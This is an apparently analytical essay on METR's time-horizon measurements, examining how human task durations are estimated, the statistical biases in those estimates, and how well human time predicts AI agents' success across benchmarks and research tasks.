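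METR then sets aside the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. A single very slow person therefore affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times on a task tend to differ by multiples, and because it predicted agents' success better. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

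The shortest tasks take seconds. In one, the person sees four file names and picks the file most likely to contain a password. METR's usual procedure adds seconds or tens of seconds to each recorded time, so METR staff did these tasks in a web application that stops the clock as soon as they answer.

In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave experts a fixed time on the hardest machine-learning tasks and measured their scores. The 61 experts made 71 attempts, each with eight hours to get the best result they could on one of seven open-ended problems. Kwa and colleagues assigned these tasks a human time of eight hours, and counted an agent as successful if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The designers chose the eight-hour limit, so it doesn't show which of the problems is hardest for people.

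Measured times also include work that has little to do with a task's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on 5- to 15-minute tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

### What happens when only successful attempts count

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five people would need 2, 4, 6, 12 and 20 hours for a task, but everyone has to stop after eight hours. Only three succeed, so the task's rating is the geometric mean of their times, 3.6 hours. With all five times included, it would be 6.5 hours.

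The bias is likely to be largest for long tasks, because more people fail them. Of about 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks Kwa and colleagues selected, 286 were successful and usable, and the success rate on the longer tasks was often below 50%. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raises the same problem, pointing out that METR let people drop tasks when they were making no progress and in effect cut most attempts off at eight hours.

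METR left the failures out because some people lacked the expertise for a particular task and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they could expect to earn more. When Kwa and colleagues counted all the failures and calculated a time horizon for people in the same way as for agents, it came to only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low.

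Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for incomplete durations, would treat a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes that person more than six hours, without guessing how much more. METR expects this would lengthen its measured times. The method works well if people stop for unrelated reasons, such as an interruption, but it underestimates the time needed if they stop because they realise they are far from finishing.

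### How many of METR's times are estimates

If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR's researchers estimate its length, sometimes with an outside expert's help. They use evidence such as the length of informal test runs and the measured times for similar tasks. In the first version of the suite, from March 2025, 21 of 169 tasks (12%) had estimated times. Nguyen and Fithian put the share at 29% for the current suite, or about 66 of 228 tasks. METR measured times for a different 66 tasks, the shortest ones, so about 41% of the other 162 have estimated times.

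Most of the longest tasks have estimated rather than measured times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 announcement of the current suite, reports measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The suite also contains five RE-Bench tasks, all with a human time of eight hours, so these are probably the same five. If so, METR has not measured how long people take to finish any task in this group. The estimates can also change, as they did when METR updated the suite and revised the human times of 26 tasks.

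### Whose time counts

A person who knows a project well can finish a task in a fraction of the time that an equally skilled outsider needs. Kwa and colleagues tested this on issues from one of METR's own software repositories. They compared how long the issues took the people who maintain the repository's code and how long they took contractors like those METR uses for its other measurements. A maintainer then scored each solution from 0 to 1.

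| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 0.25 |
| 9-2 (slightly different version for the contractor) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on the four issues, though four are too few for a precise ratio. The contractor's work on issue 8 still needed changes before the maintainers could use it, so the true gap there is larger. Issue 11, which had the largest gap, only required simple comments in ten files. The contractors often had to learn about tools or statistical methods that the maintainers used regularly.

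Issue 11 would have been a five-minute task if a maintainer had rated it, but it was a 90-minute task for an outsider. Three AI models that Kwa and colleagues ran on the issues did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and worse than expected from the maintainers' times. METR therefore recommends reading its times as those of a new hire or freelancer with little or no knowledge of the project. Skill can matter as well as familiarity, and METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors.

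Difficulty ratings on other benchmarks are based on different kinds of people. ReplicationBench's scale is based on an expert in the field who didn't write the paper, and SWE-bench Verified's on someone with a few hours' familiarity with the code. *WeirdML time horizons*, an analysis of a machine-learning benchmark, uses a median AI researcher working without AI assistance. The people who attempted RE-Bench could use AI tools, which may have raised the score that an agent has to match. A task rated at four hours on one of these benchmarks could therefore be rated at two or ten hours on another.

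### How accurate are the estimates?

A few benchmarks have compared experts' estimates with the time people then took. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, the estimates averaged 12.5 hours per task, about 31% below the analysts' average of more than 18 hours. A finance professional who had helped design the tasks made the estimates and assumed efficient work in a familiar routine. The analysts had to follow an unfamiliar marking scheme and spent some of their time on presentation slides and other extras.

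The experts behind *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of work in consulting, banking and law, instead overestimated how long tasks would take. Other experts, who hadn't written or reviewed the tasks, did 96 of them from scratch. The estimates for these tasks averaged 1.70 hours, 24% more than the actual average of 1.37 hours. (The paper gives 33% because it compares the actual times with the average estimate for the whole benchmark, 1.82 hours.) Experts evidently don't always underestimate, so a single correction factor wouldn't work for all benchmarks.

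Both comparisons use averages, so errors on individual tasks can cancel out. METR (2026) examined the individual errors in a March note, using tasks that had both an advance estimate and at least one successful timed attempt. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the task's true length, taken as the geometric mean of the measured times. A task estimated at four hours could therefore easily take one hour or sixteen. The check couldn't include tasks that nobody has completed, so the estimates for those may be worse.

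Measured times also vary widely. In the same analysis, 80% of single attempts were within about a factor of three of the task's true length. This implies that when two people complete the same task, the slower one typically takes about twice as long. If errors are independent, combining four successful attempts would put 80% of the combined times within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length, but METR often has fewer than four because many attempts fail.

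Errors can also depend on a task's length. Kwa and colleagues compared the SWE-bench Verified time bands with the times their own contractors took, and found that the annotators' underestimates were largest for the easiest tasks. A fix that takes an insider ten minutes can take an outsider much longer, because the outsider must first understand the code. The bands therefore exaggerate the difference between easy and hard tasks for outsiders.

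METR's researchers have given reasons to expect errors in both directions in the times for its longest tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the times were too short because failed attempts were left out. The March note argues that most of the longest times are probably too long, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time is overestimated. The second argument seems stronger for the current suite, since leaving out failures biases only measured times, and most of the longest tasks have no measured times.

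Research on school tests gives further reason to doubt expert judgment. Impara and Plake (1998) asked 26 teachers to predict how their own students would do on each question of a district science test. The teachers were more accurate about their students as a whole than about those on the borderline of passing, but they were not very accurate about either group. Experts who rate research tasks usually have a harder job, because they must imagine a stranger with a specified level of experience.

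Agreement between raters is harder to measure because many benchmarks publish only one rating per task. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, averages the ratings of two experts on a four-point scale, which reduces random error but not errors that both experts share. When maintainers scored the same solutions to the repository issues, their scores had correlations of 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors. These scores measured quality rather than difficulty, but they suggest that people who know a project well judge work on it more consistently. The times in the table show that these people may also be poor guides to how long the work would take anyone else.

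### What rating error does to a correlation

Random errors in the ratings make difficulty look less closely related to agents' success than it really is. Some hard tasks end up with low ratings and some easy tasks with high ones, which blurs the pattern. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect in 1904. If only the difficulty ratings contain error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

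Reliability is the share of the variance in the ratings that reflects real differences between tasks. It equals V / (V + E), where V is the variance of the true difficulties and E is the variance of the errors.

Errors in the ratings weaken the observed correlation more when the tasks are closer in difficulty. According to METR's note, the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 1.05 on a natural logarithmic scale, so E is about 1.1. If a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly on that scale from one second to 30 hours, V is about 11.2 and the reliability is 0.91. A true correlation of −0.80 between difficulty and success will then be observed as about −0.76. If the tasks are spread evenly between one hour and 16 hours, V is only about 0.64, the reliability falls to 0.37, and the same true correlation will be observed as about −0.48. The experts are equally accurate in both cases,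 but in the narrow range their errors are larger than most of the real differences between tasks.

If a benchmark's research tasks are all long, a weak correlation between human difficulty ratings and agents' success rates is therefore poor evidence that difficulty for humans is unrelated to difficulty for agents. The success rates contain random error too, especially with only a few runs per task, and this weakens the correlation further.

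If an expert doubles every estimate, the correlation doesn't change, but any conclusion about the number of hours will be wrong. Other errors can strengthen the correlation. An expert who has seen agents fail a task may rate it harder for that reason. Confusing instructions can also slow people down and make agents fail, which looks like evidence that people and agents find the same work hard.

Researchers can correct for random error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. In the narrow example, −0.48 divided by 0.61 gives back approximately −0.80. But to know how large the errors are, they need several independent ratings or timed attempts for at least some of the tasks. METR can make a rough correction, but this isn't possible for a benchmark with only one expert's rating for each task.

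## How well does human difficulty predict whether an agent succeeds?

Human time predicts agents' success well on METR's software tasks, and most of the evidence on this question comes from that one suite. For the first version, released in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks with human times from one second to 30 hours. They ran 16 language models on the tasks, about eight times per task, and calculated each task's average success rate over all the models. A straight line relating those averages to the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks (R² ≈ 0.80, a correlation of about −0.89).

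### What the 80% covers

The regression describes an average over many models. The weakest, GPT-2 from 2019, has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people two seconds, while the strongest, OpenAI's o3, has the same chance on tasks that take people 110 minutes. Each model's success rate drops around a different task length, so averaging them produces one long, gradual decline. Averaging also hides cases in which one model fails a task that a similar model completes. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they could complete, so the models' failures overlap heavily but not completely.

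The wide range of task lengths also raises R². Sixty-six of the 170 tasks take people 30 seconds or less, and models unsurprisingly do these more reliably than tasks that take hours. A research benchmark has few tasks this short, so it is more useful to know how well human time predicts success among tasks that take hours.

A rough calculation shows how much the range could matter. Suppose that tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. If the same line holds among the long tasks, then

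R² (long tasks) = 1 / (1 + k (1 − R²) / R²)

where k is the variance of log human time over the full range divided by its variance among the long tasks. The full range covers 16.7 doublings and the range from one hour to 30 hours covers 4.9, so k = (16.7 / 4.9)² = 11.6. With R² = 0.80 overall, the formula gives 0.26 for the long tasks, or a correlation of about −0.51. For all tasks longer than a minute, R² would be about 0.63.

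The real value for long tasks could be higher. The older models complete almost none of them, which keeps the averages close to zero and limits how much they can vary. But even with an R² of 0.8 over the whole suite, the relation could be much weaker among tasks as long as those in research benchmarks.

The seven RE-Bench tasks, the most research-like in the suite, all have the same human time of eight hours, so they can't show whether longer machine-learning research is harder for agents.

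### From the success curve to the time horizon

An agent's time horizon comes from the success curve that Kwa and colleagues fitted to its results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, t is human time and h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon is the length of a task for a person, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

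With logarithms to base 2, β shows how much each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a study from July 2025, puts the average β on the software suite at roughly 0.6. An agent with that slope and a horizon of two hours would have these chances:

| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
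| Probability of success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

For example, a one-hour task gives log₂ 2 − log₂ 1 = 1, so p = σ(0.6) = 0.65. The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, the human time at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39, and 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues similarly found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

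The slope, β, matters as much as the horizon for judging how well human time predicts success. If β were 0.25 instead of 0.6, an agent with the same two-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of under three minutes and would still complete about a third of 16-hour tasks. Human time would then be a weak predictor of whether the agent could do a task.

A 50% success rate at a given task length can be an average over tasks the model always completes and tasks it always fails. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the success rate on the mixed tasks is near one half, differences between tasks account for two thirds of the variance in outcomes, and luck between runs accounts for the other third. Human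 time can explain very little of the differences between these tasks, because the longest takes people at most twice as long as the shortest.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset when they looked at every set of repeated runs by one AI system on one task. All the runs agreed in 83% of the sets, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent and the fitted curves gave the true chances of success. An agent usually either can or can't do a particular task, and the time the task takes humans only shifts the odds that the agent can do it. Running each task more often therefore provides less information than adding new tasks.

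### How long are current horizons?

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the new estimates in minutes.

| Model | Horizon, 170-task suite | Horizon, 228-task suite | Confidence interval, 228-task suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
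| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by more than half, although neither model had changed. METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and to chance. Kwa and colleagues had already warned that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models, so a new sample of tasks can change the horizons even if every human time is correct.

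The estimates also depend on the statistical methods. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post from November (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth rate is more reliable than the horizon estimated for any one model.

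Estimates of long horizons are especially uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026), reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that most of the human times for those tasks are estimates. The best models also complete nearly everything in the suite, so they are hard to tell apart.

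To see why the interval is so wide, suppose two agents have horizons of 12 and 24 hours and the usual slope of 0.6. Their expected success rates on eight-hour tasks are 59% and 72%. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If an agent either always completes or always fails each one, random variation in which tasks were selected gives its success rate a standard error of about nine percentage points. Doubling the horizon raises the expected rate by 13 points, so these tasks are barely enough to detect it.

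METR acknowledges this limit on its results page. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. METR has since added tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new work that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

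### Replacing the straight line with a curve

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested that assumption in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

They started from a version of METR's model in which all the agents share one slope:

log-odds of success = α_j − β log₂ t

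Here α_j is the ability of agent j. METR's headline method fits a separate slope for each agent, but the shared slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of the 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used.

They then replaced log₂ t with a function f:

log-odds of success = α_j − β f(log₂ t)

The function is a spline, a smooth curve made by joining several short pieces. It can be steep in one place and flat in another, but it can never fall, so the model still assumes that tasks don't get easier on average as they get longer. All the agents share the same f. METR had tried a separate spline for each agent, which predicted no better than the straight line. Nguyen and Fithian think a shared one works better because it draws on every agent's results.

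Their fuller model also gives each task i its own hidden difficulty θ_i:

log-odds of success = α_j − β θ_i

θ_i = f(log₂ t_i) + family effect + task effect

The function f now gives the typical difficulty of tasks of a given length. The family effect covers groups of similar tasks, which tend to be easier or harder together, and the task effect covers whatever is specific to a single task. A task that takes a human 20 minutes but that almost every agent fails can therefore get a high difficulty. The model also allows for correlation between repeated runs by one agent on one task, so eight identical failures don't count as eight independent pieces of evidence.

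To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model on four groups and predicted results in the fifth. Keeping whole families together prevents a model from doing well just because it was fitted on a nearly identical task. Both new models had better average scores than the straight line on all 12 measures. The improvement came mostly from agents of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest agents, the three models gave nearly the same curves.

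Human time predicted difficulty well over the suite as a whole. Nguyen and Fithian judged the relation strong by comparing it with a line along which human time explains half the variance in difficulty, equivalent to a correlation of 0.71. But between about two and 30 minutes, f is nearly flat, so knowing that one task takes people ten times as long as another barely helps predict which is harder for an agent. Elsewhere the relation is close to a straight line, including among tasks that take hours. The relation among these long tasks is better news for research benchmarks than the calculation from R² alone suggests, though this part of the curve is based on few tasks and largely on estimated times.

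#### Why equal ratios aren't equal steps

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold rise from three minutes to 30 looks as large as one from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian's curve implies that the first rise is much easier to achieve.

In an invented example, β is 0.6, and difficulty rises by 0.1 units for each doubling of human time between three and 30 minutes and by 1 unit for each doubling above 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in time is 3.3 doublings. An agent with a three-minute horizon then has a 45% chance of succeeding on 30-minute tasks, since σ(−0.6 × 0.33) = 0.45, and needs only a small improvement to reach 50% and so raise its horizon tenfold. An agent with a 30-minute horizon has only a 12% chance on five-hour tasks, since σ(−0.6 × 3.3) = 0.12, and must improve ten times as much to raise its horizon tenfold.

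A benchmark with a logarithmic rating scale has the same problem. If level 1 on ReplicationBench means five minutes and each level multiplies the time by 2.5, levels 1 to 3 run from five minutes to about half an hour, which is within the flat region on METR's tasks. Nobody has shown that astrophysics tasks follow the same curve. But even if the experts judged the human times perfectly, going from level 1 to level 2 may not change an agent's chance of success by the same amount as going from level 5 to level 6.

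METR's longest tasks in the analysis take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect tasks lasting weeks to follow the same trend. The curve could flatten again or become much steeper.

#### Abilities that match the horizons

Nguyen and Fithian also compared their ability estimates α_j with METR's published horizons. Ability has no natural unit, so they stretched and shifted the estimates to fit the logarithms of the horizons. The match was almost exact (R² = 0.996), and closer than the match between METR's horizons and the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own model.

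METR's straight line has the wrong slope in the flat region but still measures overall ability well, because an agent's ability is estimated from its results on every task and the flat region is a small part of the range. The error is in converting ability into minutes, and it mainly affects agents whose horizons fall between two minutes and half an hour.

The 0.996 therefore supports using METR's horizons to compare models. It doesn't measure how well human time predicts success on a task, because both sets of numbers summarise the same agents' results on the same tasks.

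### Does the relation hold for other kinds of work?

In its July 2025 study, METR applied the same logistic model to nine existing benchmarks, adding a term for the chance of guessing correctly on multiple-choice tests. If more than half of the models on a benchmark had a slope (β) below 0.25, METR considered the relation between task length and success too weak for a meaningful time horizon. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with 1.82 at the software suite's average slope of 0.6.

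The study also covered several benchmarks outside the main nine. The measures of difficulty differed, which affects what each result can show:

| Benchmark | Type of work | Measure of difficulty | Relation with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | Software and machine learning | Human time | Strong, β about 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Human time | Stronger, β well above 0.6 |
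| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Human time | Clear for GPT-4 Turbo, weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video | Weak |
| CG-Bench | Questions about videos | Length of the relevant clips | None detected |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | Price of the job | Not significant for o1 |

On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Assuming typical lengths of one minute and 45 minutes, the log-odds of a correct answer fell by about 0.14 with each doubling of video length, without correcting for guessing. METR calculated that the success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

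Much of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, whose 3,000 questions are labeled with the parts of the video that contain the answer. Each doubling in the length of those parts lowered the success rate by an estimated 0.9 percentage points (95% interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3), so longer relevant footage made the questions slightly harder at most.

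METR's video results are a good reason not to use the length of the material as a difficulty rating, which is also relevant to research tasks with large datasets or long papers. Nguyen and Fithian cite these results as a case where human time correlates poorly with AI success, but METR measured the length of the video, not how long people took. A person who can skip through a recording may answer a question about an hour of footage in a minute or two. METR looked for data on how long people take on these questions but found none readily available, so the results don't show that human time fails to predict success on them. The same caution applies to SWE-Lancer, where the measure was the price a client paid for the work.

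GPQA Diamond is a fairer test because it has data on how long humans took. The relation between human time and model success weakened as models improved, and the best models did almost as well on the slow questions as on the quick ones. One reason may be that a model near the top of a benchmark has few failures left, and those may come from faulty questions or gaps in its knowledge. METR treats the result as noisy because there are few questions and their human times cover a narrow range.

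Some benchmarks in the study provide no evidence either way because only a total score was available. METR couldn't estimate the slope for these, so it assumed the software suite's value of 0.6. For a mock version of AIME, an American school mathematics contest, METR based human times on each question's place in the exam and increased them for questions that fewer people answer correctly. A strong relation between these times and AI success could therefore reflect how often people fail a question as much as how long they need.

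#### Different horizons in different fields

Even where human time predicts an agent's success within a field, tasks from different fields that take humans equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for agents. In METR's study, horizons were between 50 and 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen or browser, as on OSWorld and WebArena. A two-minute task of clicking through menus could therefore be as hard for an agent as a programming task that takes a human well over an hour.

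Pooling different kinds of work can make human time look like a poor predictor of difficulty even if it predicts perfectly within each kind. Suppose a benchmark is half programming and half screen work, human times in both halves are spread evenly from one minute to eight hours on a logarithmic scale, and agents' time horizon is 50 times shorter in one half than in the other. Human time then explains all of the variance in difficulty within each half, but only 45% across the whole benchmark. A benchmark designer who sees a weak overall correlation should check each type of task before dismissing the ratings.

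The broadest evidence outside software comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026), which used thousands of workers' evaluations of tasks from the labour market. Nguyen and Fithian report that human time did little to predict AI success on these tasks. Differences between occupations could explain part of the contrast with METR's suite, where the relation is strong. Differences in scoring could too, since METR scores its tasks automatically, which is more consistent than relying on workers' opinions. But most real work is varied and has no automatic scoring, so METR's result may be the less typical one.

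### How much of the evidence comes from research?

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A few involve scientific software, such as the nine-minute repair of a molecular simulation, but the suite has no systematic set of experiments or analyses from the natural sciences. GPQA Diamond covers science, but answering exam questions differs from carrying out a study. ReplicationBench is closer to scientific research, and models did worse on it at higher difficulty levels, but it has few tasks at the highest levels and no measured human times.

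OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides more evidence from research on AI itself. An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks from the company's researchers, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Between January and July, success rates generally rose in several groups. Agents still needed considerable human guidance, especially on more complex tasks. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

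These are real assignments rather than benchmark tasks, so the results are relevant but harder to interpret. Researchers' help raises success rates most on the tasks where they step in most often, so the agents' unaided success probably falls faster with task length than the recorded rates do. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. If they delegate a long task only when they expect the agent to succeed, the long tasks in the data will be unusually easy for agents.

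In November, OpenAI published further figures showing that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The same article reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, the process of running a trained model. On METR's usual slope, success would fall from 79% to 25% if a task became 16 times longer, such as a full working day instead of half an hour. If the two groups of tasks are of similar length, the type of work affects an agent's chances about as much as that increase in length. If the inference tasks are much longer, human time explains some of the gap.

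In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons from benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from METR's chart for September 2026, with figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. These ratios are uncertain. Naam obtained the 26.7 hours through a separate index of AI capabilities, not a METR measurement, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

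OpenAI's two figures also give a rough estimate of the slope, β. If agents succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 46% of the time on tasks of around three hours, β is about 0.4 per doubling of human time, lower than the 0.6 on METR's suite but above METR's minimum of 0.25. Human time would then be a useful guide to success on real research assignments, though a weaker one than on benchmark tasks. The two figures come from secondary accounts and may not cover the same agents or tasks, so this estimate could easily be wrong.

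METR's November update tested work that depends more on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Reading and rating an argument need not take a person long, so these failures may be hard to predict from human time alone.

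## Why do harder tasks defeat agents, and when do they not?

The simplest explanation for why agents fail longer tasks is that every extra minute of work brings another chance to make a mistake that ruins the attempt. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord turned this idea into a model with a single number for each agent and compared the model with METR's first results.

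### A constant chance of failure

Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. If the agent's 50% time horizon is T, its chance of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

Physicists use the same formula for radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. Under this formula, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Agents would behave this way if tasks were long chains of steps, any uncorrected mistake made the whole task fail, and agents rarely corrected their mistakes.

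The formula also determines the 80% horizon. Setting 2^(−t/T) to 0.8 gives t = 0.322 T, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, should have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Kwa and colleagues measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the estimates. It is close enough for one model, but Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate always makes them 3.1 times shorter. Because these errors all go in the same direction, they are harder to explain as noise. The formula also can't reproduce the nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found.

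Some later evidence from mathematics fits the model better. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, used 50 problems from a website where people use mathematics and programming to find a numerical answer. They measured each problem's length as the geometric mean of the five fastest human solving times, and grouped the problems into bins. If the failure rate is constant, the logarithm of the success rate falls linearly with human time. The line fitted well, with a median R² of 0.92 across 22 model setups. However, binning averages out differences between problems, and a good fit to one curve doesn't rule out others of similar shape.

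The same data can be used to test a different explanation, the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that AI systems search for solutions less efficiently than people do. If so, their search would grow faster than human time as problems got harder. Holmes and Schmitt counted the tokens each model generated per correct answer, including those from failed attempts. In 20 of 25 setups, the token count grew more slowly than human time. For a problem that takes people ten times as long, GPT-5.4 needed only about 4.4 times as many tokens. The comparison covers only problems that a model solved at least half the time, so inefficient search could still explain why models fail on the hardest ones.

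### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted a reanalysis of METR's data based on the Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change with time:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k is 1, the rate is constant. When k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and when k is above 1, it rises. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the different curves give these chances of success:

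| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 92% | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 82% | 74% | 63% | 50% | 35% | 20% | 9% |
| METR's curve, slope 0.6 | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

The constant rate gives the highest chances of success on short tasks and by far the lowest on long ones. The other two curves are close for tasks between 15 minutes and a working day, and METR's fits the data slightly better. They differ more on very short tasks. The longest task that this agent would complete 99% of the time takes a person about 36 seconds on METR's curve but six seconds on the Weibull curve. Ord therefore considers estimates of the task length for such high success rates very uncertain.

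Differences between tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall over time even if agents don't become more dependable the further they get, as Ord pointed out in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The failure rate within each task is constant. Across all tasks, though, success falls from 58% on one-hour tasks to 45% on two-hour tasks, an apparent failure rate of 23% per hour. Between four and eight hours, it falls from 36% to 25%, or about 8% per hour. The apparent rate drops because agents fail nearly all the long hard tasks, so almost all their successes on long tasks come from the easy kind.

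Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce exactly the same success curve as a mixture of tasks in which the failure rate rises as the agent works. This holds if the agent's results follow METR's curve and its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Most of METR's models meet this condition, so their success curves can't show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work through a task.

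Repeated runs can help test whether the failure rate is constant within a task. If it is, the chance of succeeding in both of two independent runs equals the chance of succeeding once on an otherwise similar task that is twice as long. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for averages over them. The curve for two successes should then match the curve for one success, shifted by one doubling of human time. A smaller shift suggests that the failure rate rises during a task.

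Zhao found a median shift of 0.66 doublings for 20 models in METR's current data. For nine of the ten models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the 95% interval was entirely below one, but when Zhao used only the tasks whose human times METR had measured, none of the ten intervals was entirely below one. The evidence for a rising rate therefore depends partly on tasks with estimated times.

It also depends on the assumption that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a whole one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. In each step, the model multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted a 24-step and a 48-step version of 100 chains, eight times each. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions. The model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs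 on the short version but only 573 of 800 on the long one. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and chains of 48 and 96 steps, accuracy on the shared steps was 31.5 percentage points lower on the longer chains.

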